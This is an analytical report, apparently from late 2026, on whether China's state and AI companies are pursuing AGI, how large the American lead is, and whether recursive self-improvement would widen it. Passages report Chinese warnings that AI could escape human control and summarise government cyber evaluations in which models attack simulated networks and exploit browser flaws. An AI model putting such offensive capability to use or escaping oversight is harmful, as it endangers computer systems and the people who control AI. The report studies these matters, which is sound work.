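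Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress in April 2026 that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology (Chan, 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). An article in American Affairs calls this view, which likens AI to electricity, perhaps the most influential in China. An article in The Wire China calls the idea of a two-country race to AGI a "powerful, yet misleading narrative".

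Chan's description fits the AI+ plan very well but the Five-Year Plan less well. China's legislature had approved the Five-Year Plan only a month before the testimony, and it probably mentions AGI as something to explore. The sceptics can show that industrial use comes first, but that doesn't mean AGI isn't a goal. Jamestown makes the opposite mistake when it treats general models, AI agents and basic research as AGI policy, a standard so loose that almost any AI policy would meet it.

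CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two camps. It interprets China's effort in four ways and concludes that the truth is a "messy and still-developing mix" of them all. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it is not the central goal for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and it might never be.

That is plausible because officials in different parts of the Chinese state have different goals. Those who fund BIGAI can want AGI while the industry ministry wants productive factories and a provincial governor wants investment. Analysts who study BIGAI and Wuhan will see an AGI programme, while those who study the AI+ targets will see a plan to spread useful software. Both groups describe something real, but they disagree about which part of the state directs the rest. So far, the money and the targets favour the officials who want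 useful software.

The mixture could also change quickly. Computing centres, trained researchers and strong companies are useful for both industrial AI and AGI, so Beijing could decide to race later without starting from nothing. Aschenbrenner expected roughly this when he wrote of the Party "waking up" to AGI.

### What officials wrote in late 2026

A government that expected AGI within a few years would have strong reasons to act differently from one that did not. *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked at a conference why the issue had not been more destabilising. Krejsa suggested that if Xi Jinping had been listening to what American labs say about AI, Xi should find even a tenuous American lead "nearly intolerable".

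The simplest explanation is that Xi did not believe the labs. But he might have believed them and thought that China could catch up by copying, or that it had no better option because it lacked chips. Calm behaviour is therefore evidence, though not conclusive, that he did not expect AGI soon.

Chinese officials treat AI as urgent. At the Politburo session that Chhabra cited to the Senate, Xi also spoke of the need to "win the advantage" in AI. *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (Yu, 2026), an article in the Party's theory journal Qiushi by the head of a state think tank, repeats Xi's view that developing AI faster is a strategic question for the country. *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era* (Guo, Jia et al., 2026), a survey that Qiushi published in spring, places China in the "first tier" of AI powers and at a critical window. These statements all treat AI as a driver of technology and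 industry, and they would make sense even if AGI were impossible.

Three publications from autumn 2026 come closer to the ideas that drive the American debate.

On 14 September TC260, a national standards committee, released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which it wrote under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. In the preface, the committee writes that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement and is accelerating itself. It calls for vigilance over whether AI's speed and direction could escape human prediction and control. This idea was found mostly among Western AI safety researchers a few years ago.

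But the committee also calls promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority". The framework is guidance, not law. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), which appears to reproduce a state television interview, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng describes it as a yardstick that regulators can hold companies to. The committee published it in both Chinese and English, so it probably had foreign readers in mind too. The preface shows that Chinese technical officials take self-improving AI seriously, but it gives no date for AGI and doesn't suggest that China intends to reach it first.

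The weekend before the framework came out, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the dangers of AI. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that Chen named six main risks, including a threat to the security of China's political regime. *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact on communist party* (The News International, 2026) reports that he saw the danger to the Party's hold on power as immediate.

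The essay is weak evidence of a belief in AGI, because an immediate danger is one that existing AI can cause, for instance by spreading rumours or helping foreign spies, and because Chen runs the ministry whose job is to find threats to the regime. It does suggest something about motives. Puel (2026) argues in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* that China's AI race is inseparable from the need to preserve Party control. A leadership with that priority has a reason to want powerful AI before its rivals, but also a reason to fear any system it might not be able to control.

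In mid-November, Qiushi published an article warning that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) cites Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment who is usually counted among the sceptics about a Chinese AGI push. Sheehan called the article's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

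Its meaning for policy is much less clear. Some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion. The Chinese term, 智能爆发, is also looser than the English "intelligence explosion", and some Chinese readers understand it as "intelligence burst". The article appeared days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, so the Party may have meant it partly as a signal to Washington. The article did not call for slowing down, and Rao reports that in September Beijing had rejected American calls to do so.

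These texts make it harder to claim that Chinese officials are unaware of, or dismiss, the idea of AI that improves itself beyond human control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) also reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers describe. But officials could fear an intelligence explosion without expecting one by 2030, and they could be preparing for one that they think American companies will cause. Those who cite the Qiushi article as proof that China is racing to build AGI would also need to show an accompanying change in budgets, chips or personnel.

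### Whether a secret programme could escape notice

China might be hiding a central project that this public evidence doesn't reveal. Outsiders have sometimes inferred secret weapons programmes from public clues and sometimes underestimated them. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from American and British journals and concluded that the Allies were secretly working on a bomb. The Soviet Union later hid a vast biological weapons programme inside Biopreparat, an apparently civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Western governments learned its true scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

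An American-style AGI project would need many chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 of its Ascend 910C processors and draws about 560 kilowatts. Half a million 910Cs would fill about 1,300 such systems and need some 730 megawatts, excluding cooling, which is most of the output of a large nuclear reactor. Together they would have less than half the raw computing power planned for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. Satellites can detect buildings, substations and cooling equipment on that scale, and can measure some of the waste heat.

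Diverting the chips would also reduce the supply for companies. Analysts estimate how many AI processors Chinese factories make and how many the country imports or smuggles in. If hundreds of thousands were diverted, companies would run short and their cloud prices would rise. American export controls also cause shortages, so this sign is easy to misread.

China's leading AI researchers would be hard to hide because they publish, change jobs, and have former colleagues and students abroad. If a few hundred of them stopped publishing around the same time, someone would notice, as Flyorov did. Travel restrictions are a weaker sign. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were advising AI leaders to avoid the United States, but a government might do that just to protect commercial secrets.

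Analysts can also detect the traces of a program without understanding them. In August 1964 American intelligence correctly identified China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur and judged that it would be ready in about two months. Analysts still thought a test that year was unlikely because they did not believe China had enough material for a bomb, but China exploded one on 16 October.

The Biopreparat method would suit AI best. Beijing could quietly direct the work of a large company that already has the chips, power supply and staff, instead of building a secret site. From outside, this would look like an ordinary company training an ordinary model. A small institute with an unconventional approach could also stay hidden, since it would need little power. It therefore seems unlikely that China has a separate secret project as large as the leading American ones, but outsiders could easily miss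 state direction of a company. That possibility is a reason to watch for such direction, but it isn't evidence that it is happening, and treating the lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment makes the belief impossible to test.

### Ratings

The claim about funding has a caveat because BIGAI is evidence that the money exists, but not that it is on the scale of a race. There is fairly good public evidence against a central project, but little good evidence either way about what Xi privately expects. The autumn texts somewhat strengthened the case that China's leaders expect AGI soon.

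| Claim | Rating | Signs that would strengthen it | Signs that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state names AGI as a goal | Supported with caveats | A national plan that defines 通用人工智能 as human-level AI and sets a target for it | Policies that carry out the Five-Year Plan and use the term for existing models |
| The state funds work towards AGI | Supported with caveats | A national budget for AGI research in the tens of billions of yuan | BIGAI and similar institutes turning to ordinary applied work |
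| The state organises a central project | Unsupported | One authority taking control of several companies' chips; leading researchers leaving public view together; a very large data centre with no known user | Chips and researchers staying spread among competing companies as models improve |
| The leaders expect AGI soon | Unsupported | Xi or the Politburo giving a timescale, or bringing forward the 2030 and 2035 targets because of AGI | New plans that keep the old dates and treat AI as one industry among several |

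## Whether Chinese AI companies are pursuing AGI

Chinese companies could be trying to build AGI even if their government is not. OpenAI named AGI as its goal years before the US government took much interest in the idea.

A company's talk of AGI is, on its own, weak evidence that it is pursuing AGI. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai, jokingly billed as "all about bubbles", to which several technology companies sent flowers when it opened. Qian points out that the term is often just a business buzzword. It can also help to sell shares. A statement counts for more if the company repeats it to different audiences, and more still if the company gives something up as a result.

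### What five companies have said and done

DeepSeek is the clearest case of a Chinese company pursuing AGI. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that selling cloud services was not the main goal: "Our aim is still to achieve AGI" (The Star's *Who is the founder of the AI startup DeepSeek?* (2025)). In May 2026, Liang spent four hours answering questions from investors in DeepSeek's first outside funding round. A purported transcript began circulating in July, and the newsletter The Low Down published parts of it in English.

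In the transcript, Liang says DeepSeek's models should first of all be useful to DeepSeek, with each model helping its researchers build the next one faster. He calls this "the fastest route to AGI". It is recursive self-improvement with people still involved. The first problem to solve is continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning after training, and Liang says nobody has found a method that works. He doesn't expect AGI to arrive at a single moment, but thinks progress may become non-linear once AI speeds up AI research.

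Liang has not confirmed the transcript, and Bloomberg had not verified it when Fortune (2026) ran its story. Fortune also reported that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments to investors. That suggests the leak was at least close to what he said.

DeepSeek has mostly acted in line with these statements. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, the company once considered closing its consumer products because it put so little effort into them, and its researchers choose their own projects for about half their working time. But Liang said few people were working on continual learning, while half of the core researchers were labelling training data. He explained that exploratory research needs ideas more than staff, and that American labs had started collecting high-quality data earlier. Much of DeepSeek's work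 in 2026 was therefore catching up.

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, grew out of Tsinghua University. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, told the columnist Thorbecke that AGI had been the company's mission since its founding in 2019. In July 2026 its founder, Tang Jie, announced a "Touch High" plan in a letter to employees, putting AGI research ahead of short-term sales. The plan has four technical priorities: long tasks, autonomous agents, "fully self-training" and "extreme safety governance" (TechNode, 2026). A letter to staff is better evidence of the company's aims than an interview before a share sale, though Tang may have expected the letter to leak.

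Zhipu had already taken a step towards self-training with GLM-5.1, a model that can rethink its approach to a coding problem over hundreds of attempts. This process improves the code but doesn't change the model. The Decoder reported that Zhipu conceded GLM-5.1 was slow to recognise dead ends and could not reliably judge its own work on tasks without a clear measure of success. Those weaknesses matter for self-training because a model can learn little from its own work if it cannot tell which of it is good.

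There is less evidence about the aims of Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told the journalist Derek Thompson that the company gives its goal as AGI and "globalization" (*How China Thinks About AI*, 2026). Its founder, Yang Zhilin, spoke at a January 2026 summit called AGI-Next alongside Tang and research leaders from Alibaba and Tencent (ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*), but speaking at such an event is weak evidence that any of their companies is pursuing AGI.

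In February 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's "primary objective" (Fortune, 2025). That September, he told Alibaba's annual cloud conference that AGI "now appears inevitable" and would lead to superintelligence (full speech in Geopolitechs, *Alibaba CEO*). In the last of the three stages he described, models would build their own training infrastructure, improve their own architectures and learn continually from the physical world. A writer who was in the audience thought this was the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously preached superintelligence (*AI Prophecy from Hangzhou*, 2025).

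The speech was also a sales pitch. Wu predicted that the world would end up with only five or six giant AI clouds, and Alibaba sells cloud services. Fourteen months later, in prepared remarks on an earnings call, Wu covered cloud revenue, chips, AI agents and online shopping without mentioning AGI or superintelligence. The omission suggests that Alibaba expects investors to judge its AI by sales, but it does not show that Wu had changed his mind, since earnings calls focus on financial results.

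Tencent shows the least sign of pursuing AGI. In its third-quarter 2026 results, it describes its new Hy4 model in terms of what the model does for products, such as the office assistant WorkBuddy. Tencent is also developing an assistant for the 1.4 billion users of its messaging app, WeChat.

### Words against money

The table compares the companies' capital spending, which now goes largely on data centres and chips. Tencent spends the most of the Chinese companies, but this doesn't show that it believes most strongly in AGI.

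| | July–September 2026 | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together | over $210 billion | up 84% |
| Tencent | 81.4 billion yuan (about $12 billion) | up 527% |
| Alibaba | 50.5 billion yuan (about $7.5 billion) | up 60% |

The American total comes from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which puts the four companies' planned capital spending for all of 2026 at $720–740 billion. The four companies outspent Tencent and Alibaba combined by more than ten to one. The comparison is rough, because Amazon's spending includes warehouses and the Chinese total omits ByteDance, another big spender, but no plausible correction would close the gap. DeepSeek raised $7 billion in its first outside round, about as much as the four American companies spend in three days.

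The gap could reflect Chinese companies' lower ambition or their lack of chips. For Tencent and Alibaba, the lack of chips explains more. Tencent's capital spending equalled 39% of its revenue for the quarter, and Alibaba's free cash flow was negative 34.5 billion yuan, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026). Companies with little interest in AI would not strain their finances like this, although the spending may be for cloud customers and office software rather than AGI.

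Both companies also say chips are holding them back. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said limits on advanced chips hinder every Chinese company, whether it builds data centres or rents them abroad, and that Tencent's next model may take longer as a result (第一财经's *腾讯：资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值* (2026)). Wu said changing rules on computing power may lead Alibaba to cut its long-term building targets. Executives have an interest in blaming chips for slower growth, but Chinese developers at Shanghai's big AI conference in July gave a similar account. They said they still relied largely on foreign chips, accessed through partners abroad, to train their best models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

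The start-ups have also been short of money. DeepSeek relied entirely on Liang's own wealth until spring 2026, when, The Information reported, it raised outside funds out of fear of Anthropic's Mythos model. Liang still supplied 40% of the round. He told investors that more money would not speed up the work on training data, because that work was limited by time.

How a company divides scarce chips is better evidence of its priorities than its total spending. Tencent attributes part of its faster cloud growth to assigning more computing power to customers, through model services and chip rental. If those chips could have trained Hy4's successor, Tencent chose revenue over a better model. But they may have been Chinese chips, which Lau considers good enough for running models, in which case Tencent gave up little by assigning them to customers. Settling the question would require knowing how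 Tencent and Alibaba divide their computing power between research and customers, which neither company publishes.

### A different picture of AGI

American labs mostly expect to reach AGI through recursive self-improvement inside data centres. Many Chinese researchers put more hope in embodied AI. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* explains how they expect it to work.

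Zhang Peng of Zhipu describes the idea as a loop in which an AI system acts, sees the result and uses it to correct itself. In his account, developers first build a "brain" that handles language and images and can predict what will happen in the world, then give it hands and feet. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, considers robots crucial for AI to understand the physical world. Song-Chun Zhu, whose state-backed institute built the virtual child Tong Tong, wants machines to form values by living among people. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, a pioneer of AI in China, expects AI to learn first from people, then from virtual environments and finally from the physical world.

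This loop would be slow, because a robot takes seconds to pick up a cup and weeks to wear out a joint, while a data centre can run thousands of software experiments at once. If these scientists are right, a lead of a few months in software matters less than the race argument assumes, and China's factories and robot makers are a serious advantage. If the American labs are right, however, superhuman software could later solve the problems China's roboticists are working on.

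Qian suspects that researchers in each country favor their theory partly because it suits their supply of chips. Chinese researchers are short of chips and have reason to prefer a theory in which chips matter less, while Americans have plenty and favor a theory in which that is an advantage.

The idea that the two countries are in different races holds better for China's professors than for its leading labs. Yao himself thinks large models will remain the foundation. Liang puts robots last, and ChinaTalk reports that he dismissed world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an action, as "irrelevant" to higher intelligence. Although Zhang talks about hands and feet, Zhipu treats coding agents as central, and Moonshot is also investing heavily in them.

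Some organisations are working on AI self-improvement. MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI wrote 80% of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed lab, reported a system that found over 100 new neural network designs in two days. Qian says that neither described its work as recursive self-improvement. Automating programming is useful whatever an organisation believes about AGI, so these reports are better evidence of what the two can do than of what they are aiming for.

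### Commitment and fast following

Chorzempa calls himself "an outlier" for thinking that Chinese companies are more committed to AGI and self-improvement than most people believe. He cites the stated goals of DeepSeek and Moonshot, and earnings calls in which other labs talk about unleashing self-improvement.

The more common view is that Chinese companies care mainly about useful products. Brookings describes them as "playing a different game" in which people other than Liang and Wu discuss AGI less. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, similarly said on a podcast (The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*) that he finds the Chinese AI community less concerned than the American one with AGI timelines and intelligence explosions.

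The two sides disagree less than it appears, because a company can sincerely want AGI and still plan to get there second. Chorzempa also says that the Chinese labs "see themselves as fast followers". A fast follower lets the leader pay to discover what works, then reproduces it more quickly and cheaply than the leader did. By Chorzempa's account, the labs also expect to benefit from American work on AI safety and security.

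Several Chinese researchers seem to expect American companies to stay ahead for now. Egypt Independent reported that at the January summit Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within a few years at 20% at most, and called even that "very optimistic". Liang told investors that the gaps between companies come down to time and cost. According to ChinaTalk, he expects America to keep its lead in capability for now, while China drives down the price.

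Giving models away, as DeepSeek does, also fits this strategy, because a company that thought a few months' lead would be decisive would not let its rivals download its best work. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, since a company that is behind has little to lose by publishing and gains users and goodwill. It would be much better evidence if a Chinese lab took the lead and kept publishing.

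Of the Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek fits the fast-follower label least well. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, is trying to be first on at least one problem, continual learning. Nobody has solved it yet, so there is no American method to copy.

### Beijing's hand

Liang told investors that "the government won't give me a single cent". ChinaTalk advises against taking this literally, since he was reassuring them that DeepSeek would manage its money carefully. In the same month, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported that a state-backed chip investment fund was due to be a lead investor, alongside Alibaba and Tencent. State money in the round would give officials a stake in DeepSeek, and perhaps a say in how it is run, but would not make it a state project.

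Beijing's influence is easier to see in the limits it sets. Lab leaders at the July conference reported no pressure to stop publishing their models, but the government was reportedly considering export restrictions on the most advanced ones. Such restrictions would end the open publishing on which several labs have built their reputations. Liang also says DeepSeek buys Huawei chips largely to support a Chinese supplier.

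Huawei's allocation of those chips is a small clue to the state's priorities. According to the leaked minutes, Huawei assigned DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies. A government directing a race to AGI would probably have given priority to the most AGI-focused lab. Huawei seems instead to have favored its biggest customers, as an ordinary supplier would.

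Official priorities also affect what companies say. Qian describes state-backed labs presenting AGI research as part of the national plan to spread AI through industry, because the plan rewards industrial adoption. These labs may therefore understate their interest in AGI in public, while a start-up preparing to sell shares may overstate its own.

### Rating

The premise that Chinese AI companies are pursuing AGI is **supported with caveats**. The evidence is good for DeepSeek and Zhipu, whose founders have said for years that AGI is their goal and have told investors or staff that it comes before sales. The evidence for Moonshot is weaker. Alibaba has publicly committed to pursuing AGI but runs its AI business mainly for cloud revenue, and there is no good evidence that Tencent has AGI as a goal.

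The stronger premise, that these companies are racing to reach AGI before the Americans, is **unsupported**. Most of the evidence is consistent with companies trying to stay close behind the Americans. The premise would become more credible if the leading Chinese labs stopped publishing their models while ahead, or moved scarce chips from serving paying customers to research.

The evidence for the weaker premise grew considerably between 2025 and late 2026. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presented the earlier debate as a dialogue between a believer and a sceptic about whether DeepSeek marked a turning point. At the start of 2025 a sceptic could dismiss DeepSeek as one eccentric founder's project. Wu's speech made that harder, and in 2026 the Zhipu letter and the leaked transcript also described plans for self-improvement to employees and investors. Thompson, who interviewed about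 a dozen specialists that September, found that experts had become less certain that China's labs were not serious about AGI. However, the change is mostly in stated plans, and in November Alibaba was considering building fewer data centres than it had intended.

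## How large the American lead is and whether it would grow

Almost everyone who tests Chinese AI models finds them behind American ones. Estimates of how long Chinese models take to match what American models can already do range from about two to ten months. The claim that a small lead will become decisive depends on the lead growing, because a permanent three-month lead is a modest advantage when AI progresses at an ordinary pace.

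### Turning a score into months

Testers usually measure a lead by giving many models the same problems, plotting the best score against the date, and finding when the leader first reached the follower's current score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this on 3 December 2026 for models anyone can download and run. The best of these was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points on a combined index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier.

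The size of the lead depends on the date and on what counts as a match. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released it on 4 November, but the lag then grew daily because no better open-weight model came out. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) of the research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026, or six months under a stricter matching rule.

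A lag in months is a difference in ability divided by the speed of progress. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) gives an example that measures ability by the length of task a model can complete, based on how long the task takes a person. The best closed models, which only their makers can run, handled tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open models could. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. A ratio of 1.74 is 0.8 of a doubling, so the open models lagged by 0.8 × 5.5 months, or 4.4 months. If closed models were improving twice as fast, the same difference in ability would be a lag of 2.2 months.

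The US government's estimate of the lead is larger, with CAISI (2026), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, putting DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. Its method is also more elaborate. It gives each model an ability θ and each test problem a difficulty δ. The model's chance of solving the problem is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped function that equals 50% when ability and difficulty are the same. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then compares models on one scale.

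On that scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On a problem that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. DeepSeek's score was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

### Why the measurements disagree

DeepSeek's own results for the same model implied a lag of about two months. DeepSeek chose its benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) knowing how its model did on them, whereas CAISI fixed its list in advance and included problems outsiders could not have seen. *How far behind are open models?*, a broader comparison, found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private ones and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can train on public problems or similar ones. American companies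 can do this too, so the pattern suggests that makers of open models do it more, or that their models handle unfamiliar problems less well. In either case, private tests are the better guide to what a model can do in new situations.

The lag also varies by ability. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100% on a mathematics contest that was too easy to separate them. On a set of difficult hacking challenges, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%.

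Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, is an even clearer case. By Raschka's method it was 95 days behind when its weights came out in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in which Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and the best American models got to 28.5. In a second test, on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the best American models ran code of their choosing on the target in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did not do so in any.

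Chinese models are sometimes less far behind in hacking than they are overall, however. CAISI judged Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, to be similar to an American model from December overall and to one from February in hacking. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind in hacking, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranked Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, as the best open model at hacking.

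In April, Treasury Secretary Bessent said of Mythos that it is very hard to catch up after such a jump. GLM-5.3 is a useful test of that claim. By September, Anthropic's researchers were writing that comparable models "have now arrived". Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos, could build complete software attacks on its own. They do not claim that it was equally good, and Anthropic had by then released better models. But Mythos's head start in the ability that had impressed Bessent was about five months.

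Most of these comparisons use the gap between open and closed models as a stand-in for the gap between China and America, which works only while the best Chinese models are open. All of them also leave out models that companies have built but not released, as Raschka acknowledges. For example, a chart of public models would have missed Mythos while only selected partners had it. Counting such models could lengthen the estimated American lead by some months, unless Chinese labs are holding back their own models for as long.

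| Tester | Date | Ability | Model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | April 2026 | Five fields combined | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | General | Best open models | 4 months |
| CAISI | June 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| UK AISI | 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

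Officials' figures add little to the test results. Bessent's April estimate of three to six months was within the range of the tests. In late May he said China was "trailing substantially", according to IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*, but no test had changed enough in those six weeks to explain the difference in tone. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of 6 to 12 months until Kimi K3 appeared. Nathan Lambert, who covers open models in the newsletter Interconnects, thought Kimi K3 had cut the gap from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five.

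### When self-improvement speeds up

Whether such a lead would widen depends on recursive self-improvement. Economists who study it use a simple model. Let A be the level of a lab's AI software, so that A doubles when the lab can get the same ability from half the compute. Let R be its research effort. Then:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research effort helps. It is usually below 1, because some work is duplicated when the staff doubles. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder each new improvement is to find than the last.

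While people do the research, R grows only as fast as a lab can hire. Once AI does the research, R rises with A, because software twice as efficient lets the lab run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Substituting A for R makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β), so growth speeds up as A rises if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers usually compare the two using the ratio r = λ/β, which is above 1 when growth speeds up. An r of 1.2 means each doubling of research effort eventually yields 1.2 doublings of software efficiency.

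Small differences in r have large effects. Suppose β is 1 and software at first doubles every 12 months. After ten doublings, it would double every 3 months if r is 1.2, but every 48 months if r is 0.8.

Even with r below 1, progress would jump when AI first took over the research, because R would rise suddenly. If a lab went from the equivalent of 1,000 researchers to 100,000 and λ was 0.5, progress would be ten times as fast at first, then slow down. It would keep accelerating only if r exceeded 1.

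Nobody knows r for frontier AI. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (2024) estimated it from the history of several kinds of software. The estimate was about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, which has unusually detailed records. For computer vision, the central estimate was above 1, with a wide margin of error. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. They gave about a 60% chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress ten years into one.

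These estimates all come from fields in which computing power was growing along with research effort, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the additional computing power.

### Experiments need chips

The main objection to a software-driven explosion is that AI researchers cannot make up for a shortage of experiments by reasoning alone. A new training method may look good on paper and fail when someone runs it. Suppose a research project spends 60% of its time on coding and analysis and 40% waiting for experiments. If AI did the coding and analysis instantly, the project would finish only 2.5 times as fast.

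People who expect AI to improve itself quickly reply that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and that tireless automated researchers would choose experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. This is reasonable for discoveries that carry over from small models to large ones, but less convincing for those that show up only at full scale.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on spending and staff at four leading labs to estimate how easily researchers can substitute for compute. Under one set of assumptions, researchers could do so easily. Under the alternative assumption that the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest models, they could barely do so at all. The data fitted both versions, so the result depended on which assumption was used.

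If the computing power available for experiments limits AI progress, progress will be slower everywhere than enthusiasts expect, but the country with fewer chips will be slowed more. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022, and China about 10%. The chip shortage that critics cite as an argument against an intelligence explosion could therefore also help America stay ahead.

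### What becomes of a three-month lead

Suppose that a follower travels the same path as the leader three months later. At ordinary speed, it is behind by three months' worth of progress. If the leader speeds up tenfold, the follower is soon behind by as much progress as the leader used to make in 30 months, although it still reaches each point three months after the leader.

The table continues the example. The leader speeds up tenfold at month 0, runs out of easy improvements at month 6 and returns to ordinary speed. The follower does the same three months later. The table gives progress in months at ordinary speed, counted from the follower's starting point.

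| Month | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 13 | 1 | 12 |
| 3 | 33 | 3 | 30 |
| 6 | 63 | 33 | 30 |
| 7 | 64 | 43 | 21 |
| 9 | 66 | 63 | 3 |

The gap grows tenfold and then shrinks back to the original 3. A leader that wanted to use its advantage decisively would have about three months at the peak, and whether it could turn better AI into power that quickly is a separate question. The leader would have to maintain its speed to keep the gap wide, and to widen it further it would have to keep accelerating, which requires r to stay above 1. No physical process accelerates forever, so at some point the follower starts to catch up.

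Leaks shorten the episode. If the follower learns how to speed up after one month instead of three, the gap never exceeds 12 normal months. If it steals the leader's model, the gap disappears that day, provided it has the chips to run the model. Some of this may already be happening through distillation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Graphistry suspected Zhipu of distilling GLM-5.2 from two American models. They had no proof, and Zhipu did not comment.

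The assumption that the follower takes the same path can also fail in the leader's favour. If a chip shortage limits the follower to a fivefold speed-up, it needs 12 months to cover what the leader covered in six. It reaches the leader's month-6 level at month 15, nine months late, so its lag has tripled in calendar time as well. Anthropic makes this version of the argument in *2028*. It depends on how far the follower's speed-up falls short of the leader's, which no one has measured for Chinese labs.

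### How much research AI does now

The example assumed a tenfold speed-up. The best evidence on the actual speed-up comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and looking at internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to tasks where it is clear what counts as success. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true multiple was 1.3 or 3, and it guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the present acceleration. Growth in training compute does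 not explain the acceleration, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

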